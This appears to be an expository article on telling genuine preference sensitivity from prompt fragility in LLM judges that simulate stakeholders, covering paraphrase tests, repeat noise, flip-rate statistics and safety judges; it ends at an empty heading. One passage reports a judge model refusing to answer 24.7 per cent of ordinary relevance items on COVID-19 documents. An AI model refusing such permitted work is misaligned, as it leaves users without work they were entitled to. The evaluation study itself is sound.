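# Telling preference sensitivity from prompt fragility in simulated stakeholder judges

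## What a simulated stakeholder judge is and how it can go wrong

A simulated stakeholder judge is a language model that takes a description of what a person or group values, along with a proposal, and predicts how that person or group would judge the proposal. The description of their values is called the preference description, and the model's output is called the verdict. A verdict can be accept or reject, a choice between options, or a score. Researchers use these judges to estimate how people would respond to policies or statements they haven't yet seen.

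A verdict often changes when someone edits the preference description. The change is preference sensitivity if the edit altered what the stakeholder wants and the verdict moved accordingly, and prompt fragility if the edit altered only the wording, order or format. The model may also have given a different answer just because it was run again. These causes look the same in a single pair of verdicts, so separating them takes experiments.

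Suppose a resident lives above a town square and values quiet over jobs. The council proposes a night market there, with music until midnight at weekends and sixty part-time jobs at the stalls. Given a description of her preferences and the proposal, a judge should return "reject". If the description is changed so that she values jobs over quiet, the judge should return "accept" for the same plan. In symbols, the judge is a function J(d, p) that maps a preference description d and a proposal p to a verdict.

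*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a function of nearly this kind in its theory of collective decisions on open-ended questions. Each participant has a utility function that assigns a number to every possible statement, including statements no one has written yet. A "discriminative query" takes a participant and a statement and returns that number. In practice, a language model answers the query from what the participant has written about their opinions. This creates a problem because the model's input is a text rather than the person. A person has one set of preferences at a given moment, but any number of texts can describe them, and the model isn't guaranteed to give the same verdict for all of those texts.

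### What the judges are for

People cannot answer questions about every proposal. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare policies for reducing harms that generative AI may cause in the media. Lay participants had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation alone, which combine into 2³¹ possible policies, just over two billion. For a given set of measures, a language model rewrites short stories about the harm as if those measures were in force, and someone then has to rate how severe the harm still is. The search visited only some of the combinations, but asking lay people to rate even those would have cost too much and taken too long, so Barnett and colleagues used a model prompted to reproduce human ratings. They add that simulations should support decision-makers and never replace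 them.

Governments have a similar need. US federal agencies invite public comment on proposed rules, and at least seven report using AI tools to help analyse the comments (*DOCKET*; Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026). A model could also predict likely objections before a rule is published, but in the paper's tests only 18 to 30 per cent of model-generated feedback aligned with real comments.

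Fish and colleagues use their judge for a group decision. Their procedure took the free-text opinions of 100 US residents about abortion policy and produced five statements meant to represent the whole group. The judge estimated how well a statement would suit each person.

A more philosophical motive comes from contractualism, a family of views on which the right rules are those that the affected parties would agree to under suitable conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards that stakeholders negotiate for each system's social role, rather than maximise an aggregate of everyone's preferences. Negotiation is slow, however, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers it "generally infeasible" to convene everyone whom a decision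 affects. It proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement with methods that need fewer resources. A settled rule is enough for routine cases, but in unusual or weighty ones the system can simulate the negotiation, using a model of what each party wants. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the night market, a town bans noise after ten in the evening, but all the neighbours of one New Year's Eve party have agreed to it. A system that knew this could justify an exception.

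Levine and colleagues express the ideal agreement as the arrangement x that maximises a product, ∏ Δuᵢ(x), where Δuᵢ(x) is what party i gains compared with no agreement. If the resident above the square gains nothing, the product is zero, however much the stallholders earn. In a simulated bargain her gain is an estimate, so a judge that gets her description wrong can recommend an arrangement she would refuse. Levine and colleagues also suggest that AI debaters could represent different stakeholders, that a human committee could accept or reject the bargains they reach, and that developers could train further models on the accepted ones. The error could then carry over into those models unless the committee noticed that one of the parties had the wrong preferences.

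### Stability and responsiveness

A usable judge must give the same verdict when only the wording of the description changes, and its verdict must move in the right direction when a relevant value changes. A paraphrase test checks stability. If the description is reworded as "peace at night matters more to her than local employment", the judge should still answer "reject". A content edit, which changes a stated value, checks responsiveness. If the description is changed to "she would put up with noise for the sake of local employment", the judge should answer "accept".

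A responsive judge may rightly keep its verdict at "reject" after an edit that makes the resident slightly less attached to quiet. A score might show a small change that an accept-or-reject verdict hides. Weakening her wish for quiet should never turn an "accept" into a "reject", and reversing her priorities should flip the verdict on a plan whose acceptability depends on them.

| | Verdicts stay fixed after rewording | Verdicts change after rewording |
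|---|---|---|
| Verdicts move the right way after a content edit | Follows the stated values | Follows the stated values but also reacts to wording |
| Verdicts do not reliably move the right way | Constant judge, for example one that always accepts | Random judge, for example one that tosses a coin |

A constant judge gives the same verdict whatever the prompt says, so it passes any paraphrase test. It approves the market both for the resident who wants quiet and for the one who wants jobs, and its flip rate, the share of cases in which two versions of a prompt receive different verdicts, is zero. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, guard against this in their measurements, since a model that defaults to one option would otherwise look steady. A constant judge would also undermine the guarantee of representation in Fish and colleagues' procedure,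 which is that no sufficiently large group may share a statement that all its members rate above some threshold while they all rate the statements they received below it. If the judge gives every statement the same rating, no such group can exist, so any five statements satisfy the guarantee on paper.

The random judge accepts with probability q whatever the description says, so two independent runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). With a fair coin, content edits and rewordings each flip half the verdicts, and someone who looks only at how many verdicts the content edits flip could mistake this for a strong response to values. Changes from accept to reject and from reject to accept each have probability q(1 − q), so for any q strictly between 0 and 1, only half of all flips go in the expected direction. Real judges are steadier than a coin, but they have some repeat noise, meaning disagreement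 between runs of the identical prompt, which needs separate measurement.

Making a model better at ignoring irrelevant changes can make it worse at responding to changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers hardened against tiny input changes that flip the prediction. When they made small changes that altered what human labellers saw in the picture, the hardened classifiers kept their old answer. The defences reduced accuracy on these cases. A language model with a preference description is a different kind of system, so the trade-off may not carry over. But anyone who adjusts a judge's prompt until paraphrases stop flipping its verdicts ought to test again whether the verdicts respond to content edits.

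### The keyword-matching judge

A judge can also land in the best cell of the table for a bad reason. Suppose it rejects the night market whenever the stakeholder's description contains the word "quiet" and accepts it otherwise. Its verdict stays the same under any rewording that keeps the word, and it flips the right way when a content edit replaces "quiet" with "lively streets". The defect appears only when the description expresses a preference for quiet without using the word, or uses the word without expressing that preference.

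| Preference description | Verdict the values imply | Verdict of the keyword-matching judge |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet evenings matter more to her than jobs. | Reject | Reject |
| She wants jobs here and is indifferent to quiet. | Accept | Reject |
| She cannot bear noise after dark, whatever work it brings. | Reject | Accept |
| She wants jobs here and likes a busy square. | Accept | Accept |

A tester in a hurry would probably write one resident who wants quiet evenings and another who wants a busy square, and the judge would pass the test. The useful cases are a resident who is indifferent to quiet and one who cannot bear noise.

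Language models have a tendency like this. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave models openings such as "He likes yellow. He works as a", which GPT-4o completed with "school bus driver". They called the effect semantic leakage, meaning that an irrelevant word in the prompt shifts the answer towards the word's own associations. To measure it, they also had each model answer without the sentence about what he likes, and counted how often including that sentence brought the answer closer in meaning to the thing he likes. All 13 models scored above the 50 per cent expected by chance, with scores between 61 and 86 per cent depending on the model and the measure of similarity.

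Leakage also occurs when the preference belongs to someone else, so it can't be explained only as the model guessing that a man who likes yellow is slightly more likely to drive a yellow bus. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Leakage stayed above chance in all nine models, and in four of them it was stronger than when both sentences were about the same man. They found the same pattern with gender stereotypes. When a prompt merely placed something stereotypically feminine in a person's surroundings, such as a cosmetics store the person walked past, the share of answers that guessed a woman rose from 14.2 to 34.8 per cent.

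For the night market, this suggests that mentioning the resident's quiet-loving neighbour in her description could lead the judge to reject a plan the resident herself supports. We can't infer from these results how often that would happen, because none of the nine models tested had a proposal to evaluate. The rates may well differ for the strongest models of late 2026, since eight of the nine were small open models with three to eight billion parameters and the ninth was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

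### Where the paired tests come from

Researchers found language models matching keywords well before anyone used chat models to simulate stakeholders. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 77 per cent on a task that required picking the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, traced the score to cue words, above all "not". Given only the two candidate assumptions, without the claim or the reason, BERT still scored 71 per cent. Niven and Kao then added a mirror image of every item, with the claim negated and the right answer swapped, so that a cue word pointed to the wrong answer as often as to the right one. BERT's best score fell to 53 per cent, close to chance.

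Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned checks like these into a general method, CheckList. They borrowed from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where a tester who does not know a program's correct output may still know how two outputs should relate. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the prediction. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. In tweets to airlines, for example, swapping one place name for another should not alter the sentiment, and adding "You are lame." should not make it more positive. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8 per cent of the place-name tests and 34.6 per cent of the tests that added a negative phrase. The services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon failed at least 90 per cent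 of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which is roughly what one would expect if "awful" counted for more than the negation after it.

Those services date from 2019, so their failure rates are out of date. The method still suits simulated judges well, because a tester who can't know what the resident would say about a market that does not exist can know that two descriptions with the same meaning deserve the same verdict.

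*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes contrast sets, a close precursor of content edits. These are clusters of test items that differ by small edits, most of which change the right answer. A model counts as consistent on a cluster only if it gets every item right. Across ten existing datasets, performance was up to 25 per cent lower on the contrast sets than on the original items. Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write the edits by hand. Software can paraphrase a sentence, but deciding whether an edit changes the right answer requires the ability being tested. Similarly, when a preference description is edited, someone has to work out what the new values imply for the night market before running the judge.

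### What "genuine" means

For these tests, preference sensitivity is genuine when the change in the stated value caused the change in the verdict. This means that stating the same value in other words would not have changed the verdict, but stating a different value in nearly the same words would have. The model does not need to hold values of its own to be sensitive in this sense.

In a 2026 roadmap in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues draw a related but more demanding distinction between moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Current tests do not prove competence, according to an account of the roadmap from UAB, a co-author's university. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) takes up the distinction and describes a "facsimile problem": nothing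 in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. A judge's explanation of its verdict is therefore weak evidence of what produced the verdict.

The question is narrower and easier for simulated stakeholder judges, because the preference description contains the considerations that should decide the verdict, and a tester can change one while holding the rest fixed. Still, Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a failure but cannot confirm a success, since nobody can write out every variant of an item. A judge that handles twenty descriptions of the resident correctly may still be matching some cue that all twenty share. A judge with perfect preference sensitivity could also be wrong about an actual person. A real woman who prefers quiet to jobs might welcome the market because her brother has a stall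 there, and only a comparison with real people would reveal that.

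## Separating random variation, wording and content

When a content edit to the resident's description changes the verdict on the night market, the cause may be the new value, the new wording or random variation between runs. To tell these apart, a tester needs two more comparisons in which fewer things differ.

| Comparison | What can change the verdict |
|---|---|
| The same description, run twice | Random variation |
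| The original and a reworded description | Random variation, wording |
| The original and a description with a different value | Random variation, wording, the value |

Repeat noise is the flip rate in the first row. The excess flip rate is the flip rate in either of the other rows minus repeat noise. Three studies from 2026 provide methods for these comparisons, though none tested simulated stakeholders. The models in those studies rated texts, chose between answers or answered medical questions, so the methods are more likely to apply to the resident above the square than the percentages are.

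### How often a judge contradicts itself

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions. Each model judged each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, the default for the setting that controls how random a model's output is. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that question. The figure averaged 2.9 per cent on 14 of the questions and 23.6 per cent on the other 15. It reached 56 per cent on one question. It could exceed 50 per cent because the judges were also allowed to declare a tie.

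Yagubyan calls this share a flip rate, but it is lower than the rate at which two runs disagree. If a judge accepts a plan in 90 per cent of runs and rejects it in 10 per cent, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. An average minority share of 13.6 per cent therefore means repeat noise between 13.6 and about 24 per cent, depending on how the variation is spread across questions. Some of that noise may not be random, since the order of the two answers also varied between runs.

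The answers were deliberately close in quality. When the same models scored them separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. A stakeholder judge's decision is similarly close when a proposal is near the limit of what the person would tolerate, such as a market that closes at nine instead of midnight. Repeat noise is probably highest for such proposals, so a tester should measure it for each case instead of using an average from elsewhere.

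Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, reduced the two models' figures to 2.8 and 7.9 per cent. This setting makes a judge's answers more repeatable without making the judge more certain. If a judge's probability of answering "accept" is 0.51, it will accept nearly every time at temperature zero, and a small change of wording could make it reject nearly every time.

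Yagubyan also tried a second prompt template, which asked for a "fair and unbiased evaluator" instead of an "impartial judge" and added step-by-step instructions. The majority verdict over 20 runs changed in 5 of 20 cases (ten questions put to two judges). This sample is very small, and even if the cases were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 11 to 47 per cent. Chance would explain roughly one of the five changes, because a majority of 20 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 97 per cent of the time in the study's data. The added instructions, which arguably go beyond a change of wording, may explain others.

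### Rewording the question

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) uses the same items to measure how much judges' answers vary when a prompt is repeated and when it is reworded. The latest version of the benchmark covers 25 judges from eight developers and 880 items in four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating the coherence of a text from 1 to 5, picking the more relevant of two passages, and picking the better of two responses.

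Each task has five instruction templates, which form ten possible pairs, or forty across the four tasks. For factuality, one template reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another reads "Fact-check the statement below. Reply YES (correct) or NO (incorrect)." Every item is assigned one pair of templates, A and B, and the judge answers four times: twice under A and twice under B. The score for agreement across paraphrases is

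JSS = (1/n) Σ δ(J(aᵢ), J(bᵢ)),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two versions of the prompt for item i, J gives the judge's verdict, and δ is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't. A JSS of 0.9 means that 10 per cent of verdicts flipped. The same calculation on two runs of an identical prompt gives repeat agreement. Subtracting repeat agreement from paraphrase agreement gives ΔJSS, which is the excess flip rate with a minus sign. On coherence, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself 99.8 per cent of the time on repeats and 79.2 per cent of the time across paraphrases, so its excess flip rate was 20.6 percentage points.

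| Task | Possible verdicts | Mean excess flip rate | Effect beyond 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 0.045 | Not established |
| Relevance | A or B | 0.034 | Not established |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat anything under 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results. All four averages exceed it, but models from the same developer tend to resemble each other, so three sizes of the same Qwen model are not independent evidence. When the analysis accounts for this, only coherence and factuality are confidently above the threshold. The judges include several recent models but none from OpenAI, and most are small or mid-sized. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were not consistently more stable.

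Much of the coherence effect comes from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the excess flip rate fell from 0.181 to 0.074. Most disagreements on the full scale were by a single point. A tester who asks a stakeholder judge for scores should expect more flips than one who asks for "accept" or "reject", and should look at how far the scores moved. The lower flip rate for accept-or-reject verdicts doesn't show that the judge is steadier, because a shift from a confident "accept" to a hesitant one leaves the verdict unchanged.

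### Are the paraphrases really equivalent?

For the first version of the benchmark, two annotators read all 500 pairs of prompts and marked every pair as equivalent. For the latest version, Bellibatlu and colleagues used an automatic check to confirm that both templates in a pair use the same set of answers in the same direction, that each names the quality to be judged, and that the two are not near-duplicates. No person or model rated the forty new pairs for equivalence, and Bellibatlu and colleagues state that they assume it.

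The assumption is fairly safe for one-line instructions like the two about factuality, but less safe for preference descriptions. If the proposal is a night market, "Peace at night matters more to her than local employment" is an acceptable rewording of "she values quiet over jobs". If the proposal were a daytime playground, the rewording would narrow her preference to quiet at night, and a judge that changed its verdict could be responding correctly to the new meaning. Anyone checking a paraphrase therefore needs to consider the proposal too.

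The first version, which covered 13 judges, also shows how a faulty test can make judges look unstable. One factuality template asked "Does this response contain factual errors?", so "yes" meant that the response was wrong, while under the other templates "yes" meant that it was right. A judge that answered both questions correctly was therefore counted as contradicting itself. With this template, about 37 per cent of factuality verdicts flipped, for agreement of about 0.63. The rate was almost the same for every judge, which revealed the fault, since real differences between models would have produced different rates. Bellibatlu and colleagues have since withdrawn the data behind the figure, but they stand by the inference. The same mistake is easy to make with stakeholders. A consistent judge should give opposite answers to "Would she support the market?" and "Would she object to the market?",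 so the tester has to convert the answers to a common verdict before counting flips.

On the two tasks with a choice between A and B, 12 of the 13 judges looked stable, with a perfect score of 1.000, only because they chose option A every time. Swapping the order of the options in about half the pairs revealed this, since a judge with a real preference would have chosen the better option even in position B. The latest version uses rebuilt items and shows every pair in both orders, and none of its judges always chooses A. Swapping the order is not enough for yes-or-no questions, because a judge may favor the word "yes" wherever it appears.

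Missing verdicts can distort the comparison too. On the relevance items, which come from a collection of documents about COVID-19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 24.7 per cent of the time, while Haiku 4.5 never refused. The software also could not read 33 per cent of Sonnet's answers under one template and 12 per cent under the other. The scoring counts unreadable answers as disagreement, so Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret Sonnet's apparent wording effect on this task. A stakeholder judge might likewise refuse to speak for someone under one description and comply under another, so the tester should record refusals as a separate outcome.

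### What subtraction can hide

The excess flip rate seems to remove random variation, but it can also remove a real effect. Suppose the judge accepts the night market with probability 0.5 under the original description and 0.9 under the edited one. A single verdict from each version will differ if the first is "accept" and the second "reject", or the other way round:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50.

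Two runs of the original description disagree equally often:

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50.

The excess flip rate is therefore zero, although the edit raised the chance of acceptance by 40 percentage points. If the original probability of acceptance is 0.5, the excess is zero whatever the edit does, because any new verdict has an even chance of matching the original one.

This happens when the tester measures repeat noise only on the original description. Two runs of the edited description disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the average repeat noise of the two versions is 0.34. Subtracting this average from the disagreement rate between versions leaves an excess of 0.16.

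| Chance of "accept", original → edited | Flip rate between versions | Excess over the original's repeat noise | Excess over the average repeat noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 → 0.9 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 → 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

In general, if the chance of acceptance moves from p to q, the excess over the original's repeat noise is (q − p)(1 − 2p). This can be negative when the edit makes an undecided judge more decided, as in the second row. The excess over the average of the two versions' repeat noise is (q − p)², which is never negative and doesn't depend on which version came first. Bellibatlu and colleagues, who repeat both versions, derive the same result for any number of possible verdicts. They show that ΔJSS estimates −½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)², averaged over items, where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of verdict k under the two prompts.

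Squaring the shift in probability makes small effects hard to see. A shift of 40 percentage points gives an excess of 0.16, but a shift of 10 gives only 0.01. Squaring also makes averages ambiguous, since an average excess of 0.04 could mean that 4 per cent of the verdicts reversed completely and the rest stayed fixed, or that every probability moved by 20 points. Someone deciding whether to trust the judge would want to know which had happened.

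Bellibatlu and colleagues encountered this problem when they ran Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that sent it the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. Repeat agreement on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and paraphrase agreement fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The excess flip rate fell from 0.206 to 0.124, which on its own would suggest that the judge had become less sensitive to wording. They advise checking repeat agreement first and treating a small excess as uninformative when repeat agreement is low. They set aside 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task because repeat agreement was below 0.90.

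If the tester can run each version many times, a better solution is to compare the estimated probabilities directly. If the judge accepts the market in 25 of 50 runs with the original description and in 45 of 50 with the edited one, the estimated shift is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.56. The repeat noise that cancelled the effect in the subtraction now only widens the interval, and more runs narrow it. The sign of the shift also shows that the edit made acceptance more likely, whereas a flip rate doesn't show direction. The runs need a temperature above zero, because at zero the judge would give nearly the same verdict each time and the estimates would be close to 0 or 1.

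### A content edit is also a rewording

Even a precise estimate of the shift does not show that the stated value caused it. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Compared to What?* about counterfactual prompting, the common practice of changing one detail in a prompt and attributing any change in the output to that detail. Any edit that makes the resident prefer jobs also changes the wording, and the same change of value could be worded in many other ways. In causal inference, such an edit is called a compound treatment, because the wording may have an effect of its own, as a pill's coating might.

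Yang and colleagues' opening example uses 919 medical exam questions for which the patient's sex should make no difference. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9 per cent of the answers from a DeepSeek-R1 model with eight billion parameters. Paraphrasing one sentence in each question changed 14.1 per cent, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Someone who saw only the first rate might report a gender bias. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 7.4 per cent for gender swaps and 6.0 per cent for paraphrases, a small but statistically significant difference.

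The test compares each content edit with a harmless rewording of the same text:

1. Make the content edit and measure what share of the tokens (words or pieces of words) it changes.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original so that the meaning stays the same and a similar share of tokens changes. The target is within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, take the closest one that does not exceed the target.
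3. Run the model on the original, the edited version and the paraphrase, and record the probability it gives to each possible answer.
4. For each item i, calculate how far the answer probabilities moved under the edit and how far they moved under the paraphrase. Subtract the second from the first to get Δᵢ.
5. Test the null hypothesis that the average Δᵢ is zero or less. Yang and colleagues use a one-sided paired t-test, and reject the hypothesis only if the edit moved the answers further than the paraphrase by more than chance would explain.
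6. When there are many such tests, demand stronger evidence from each. For 12 tests they divide the usual significance level of 0.05 by 12.

In step 2, the amount of text changed matters because larger rewordings flip more verdicts. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5 to 60 per cent, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6 to 14 per cent. Changing the resident's description from "she values quiet over jobs" to "she values jobs over quiet" reverses her preference by changing two words. A fair comparison would be "she prefers quiet to jobs", which also changes two words but keeps her preference the same. If the paraphrase rewrote her whole description, the preference change would have to exceed too high a flip rate.

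There are several ways to measure how far the answers moved.

| Measure | What it captures | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of verdicts that changed | Misses shifts in probability that leave the verdict the same |
| Mutual information | How well one version's verdicts predict the other's | Fails when nearly all verdicts are the same |
| Phi coefficient | Correlation between the two sets of yes-or-no verdicts; negative if the edit tends to reverse them | Fails when nearly all verdicts are the same |
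| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Distance between the two sets of probabilities for each item | Has no upper limit and depends on which version comes first |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | A symmetric version of the same distance, from 0 to 1 | Does not show direction |
| Regression coefficient | Size and direction of the average shift | Needs an edit with two opposite directions |

If the chance of "accept" moves from 0.95 to 0.85, the most likely verdict stays the same and the flip rate may not change. The two divergences detect the shift because they are calculated from the probabilities. For the first three measures, which give one number for the whole dataset, Yang and colleagues replace the t-test with a bootstrap. They resample the items 1,000 times and count how often the edit no longer has a larger effect than the paraphrase.

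### Does the test work?

A test this strict might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues ran a positive control, a case in which the edit must matter. They took 100 patient descriptions, swapped the gender as before, and asked "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped in 87 per cent of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 96 per cent for the 70B version, which was 84 and 96 points above the paraphrase baseline. Every measure they tested detected the effect. As a negative control, they kept the question and made each patient one year older. For the smaller model, Kullback–Leibler divergence was narrowly significant (p = 0.046), and the other measures did not detect an effect.

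The positive control shows only that the test can detect an enormous effect. Yang and colleagues used simulations to examine smaller ones. They started from the models' real answer probabilities, added random noise of known size, and counted how often each measure reported an effect. With no true effect, the mean false-positive rate was 0.043, slightly below the intended 0.05, and no individual test exceeded 0.075. With a moderate effect, the divergences detected it most of the time, while the flip rate, mutual information and phi reported an effect barely more often than when there was none. On a question to which the model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, mutual information and phi never detected an effect.

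This suggests that a hundred descriptions may be too few for counting flips. However, the simulated effects pushed some items towards "yes" and others towards "no" at random, whereas a change in a stakeholder's values should push the verdicts on a given proposal in one direction. A measure that accounts for direction may therefore need fewer cases.

### Earlier findings retested

MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark, reported that changes to a patient's gender or writing style influenced language models more than doctors. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama models with 100 patient descriptions and three questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They compared four kinds of edit with matched paraphrases on five measures, which gave 120 tests. Only five were significant, all for the smaller model and an edit that made the writing more emotive, with exclamations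 and words like "really". Neither swapping nor removing the patient's gender had an effect significantly different from that of paraphrasing.

Random variation between repeated runs would have been too weak a baseline on its own. In a separate analysis, Yang and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, pooled the ten answers from the original with the ten from the edited version, and shuffled them to see how large a difference chance would produce. The edit changed the answers by more than chance in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, no measure showed a significant effect against the paraphrase baseline, so a tester who had controlled only for random variation would have reported those 12 as effects of gender or style.

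The measured effect also depends on which harmless edit is used as the baseline. As an alternative baseline, Yang and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence about a family member to the start of each description. On one question, the emotive edit produced 26 points of excess flips against this baseline and 17 against the matched paraphrase. The added sentence is a much smaller change than the emotive edit, which typically changed about half the tokens. Even the matched paraphrases often changed less text than the emotive edit, which may have made the surviving effects look somewhat bigger than they were. For the gender edits, 98 per cent of the paraphrases were within the target range.

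Two other results also weakened. DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios about decisions such as loans and visas, had shown demographic effects in Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues found raw effects of similar size in the Llama models, but none of the 14 demographic contrasts was significant when compared with paraphrases. This doesn't refute the original finding, because they tested different models. In a replication of Q-Pain, a study of pain treatment, GPT-2 Large showed five significant differences between demographic groups, but in four of those cases a paraphrase also had a significant effect. I would put less weight on that comparison because it compares the results of two significance tests without testing whether one effect is larger than the other.

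These null results don't show that the models ignore gender or race. With 100 cases and a strict threshold, the test can miss a modest effect. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, for instance by making a symptom sound more serious, and the content edit would then need a larger effect to stand out. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret the results as meaning that they could not distinguish the edit from rewording.

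### Using the expected direction

Distance measures count a shift towards "accept" the same as a shift towards "reject", which discards useful information when an edit should move verdicts in a particular direction. Suppose a tester edits 100 descriptions so that each person cares more about jobs, and 15 verdicts on the market change, all from "reject" to "accept". Rewording the same descriptions without changing their meaning also changes 15 verdicts, eight one way and seven the other. A comparison of flip rates would find no difference between the two edits. Yet if each of the 15 flips after the content edit had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all of them going towards "accept" would be about 1 in 33,000.

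Yang and colleagues found a real effect of this kind when the model had to classify short professional biographies as belonging to a professor or a nurse. In Qwen3-32B, swapping the gender in 4,472 biographies flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. In the regression, a swap from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a 50 per cent chance to 38 per cent. Few answers flipped because the model's probabilities were usually far from 50 per cent. The effect was significant against both the paraphrase and the irrelevant sentence, so using a paraphrase baseline does not eliminate every finding.

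These finer measures need the model's answer probabilities, which the developers of some closed models, including Claude, do not provide. For a judge built on one of these models, the tester has to estimate the probabilities by repeatedly running the original description, the matched rewording and the content edit.

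## Safety judges given reworded and relaxed policies

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, compared repeats, rewordings and content edits on the same judges.

The safety judges assess AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. A judge reads a safety policy and a trajectory, which is a record of what the agent did, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". The policy corresponds to the preference description given to a stakeholder judge, and the trajectory corresponds to the proposal, so the method transfers easily. Researchers can edit the preference description, leave the proposal unchanged and compare the verdicts.

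The percentages may not transfer to simulated stakeholder judges. A safety policy is a list of prohibitions, while the description of the resident who lives above the square weighs quiet against jobs. None of the study's edits reverses a priority like that. Developers also train models at length on what counts as safe, but not on what one resident thinks of night markets, so her description may conflict less with a model's training than an unusual safety policy would.

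### Rewrites that keep the meaning

The base policy has six criteria. An agent behaves unsafely if, for example, it assists with illegal activity, shares user data without authorization or takes a consequential step that the user did not verify. A model that was not among the judges rewrote the policy in five ways. Weng and colleagues illustrate the rewrites with the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

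| Rewrite | The clause afterwards | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." | Same |
| Synonyms | "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." | Same |
| Position of exceptions | "When proper authorization has been verified, sharing of private information is acceptable", then a sentence calling any other sharing a violation | Same |
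| Weaker obligation | "The agent should avoid sharing private information without reasonable indication of authorization." | Changed |
| Safe behaviour first | "The agent handles private information appropriately when it verifies authorization before sharing", then a sentence on unsafe behaviour | Changed |

Three annotators compared the rewrites with the original on six dimensions. The same dimensions work for rewrites of a preference description such as "She opposes noise after ten unless the neighbours have agreed to it."

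| Dimension | Question | A rewording that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Is it still "must", "should" or "may"? | She would rather not have noise after ten unless the neighbours have agreed. |
| Scope | Does it cover the same behaviour? | She opposes music after ten unless the neighbours have agreed. |
| Exceptions | Do the same exceptions apply? | She opposes noise after ten. |
| Burden of proof | Does the same party have to justify itself? | She opposes noise after ten if the neighbours can show that they object. |
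| Default | Is the verdict the same when the facts are uncertain? | The original, plus "If nobody knows whether they agreed, she accepts it." |
| Threshold | Does it take the same amount of harm? | She opposes very loud noise after ten unless the neighbours have agreed. |

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators marked all six dimensions as preserved. Of the rewrites meant to keep the meaning, 97 per cent passed at the first attempt, and the model redid the others until they passed.

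This check is much stricter than those in most paraphrase tests, but it isn't conclusive. The annotators also found all six dimensions preserved in 30 per cent of the rewrites that were meant to change the meaning. Either those rewrites failed to change the meaning or the annotators missed some of the changes. The published examples also leave room for doubt. A home address can be private without being confidential, so the synonym rewrite arguably narrows the rule. The rewrite that moves the exception explicitly permits authorized sharing, whereas the original merely does not forbid it. Some of the flips under "equivalent" rewrites may therefore have been reasonable responses to small differences in meaning.

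### A relaxed policy

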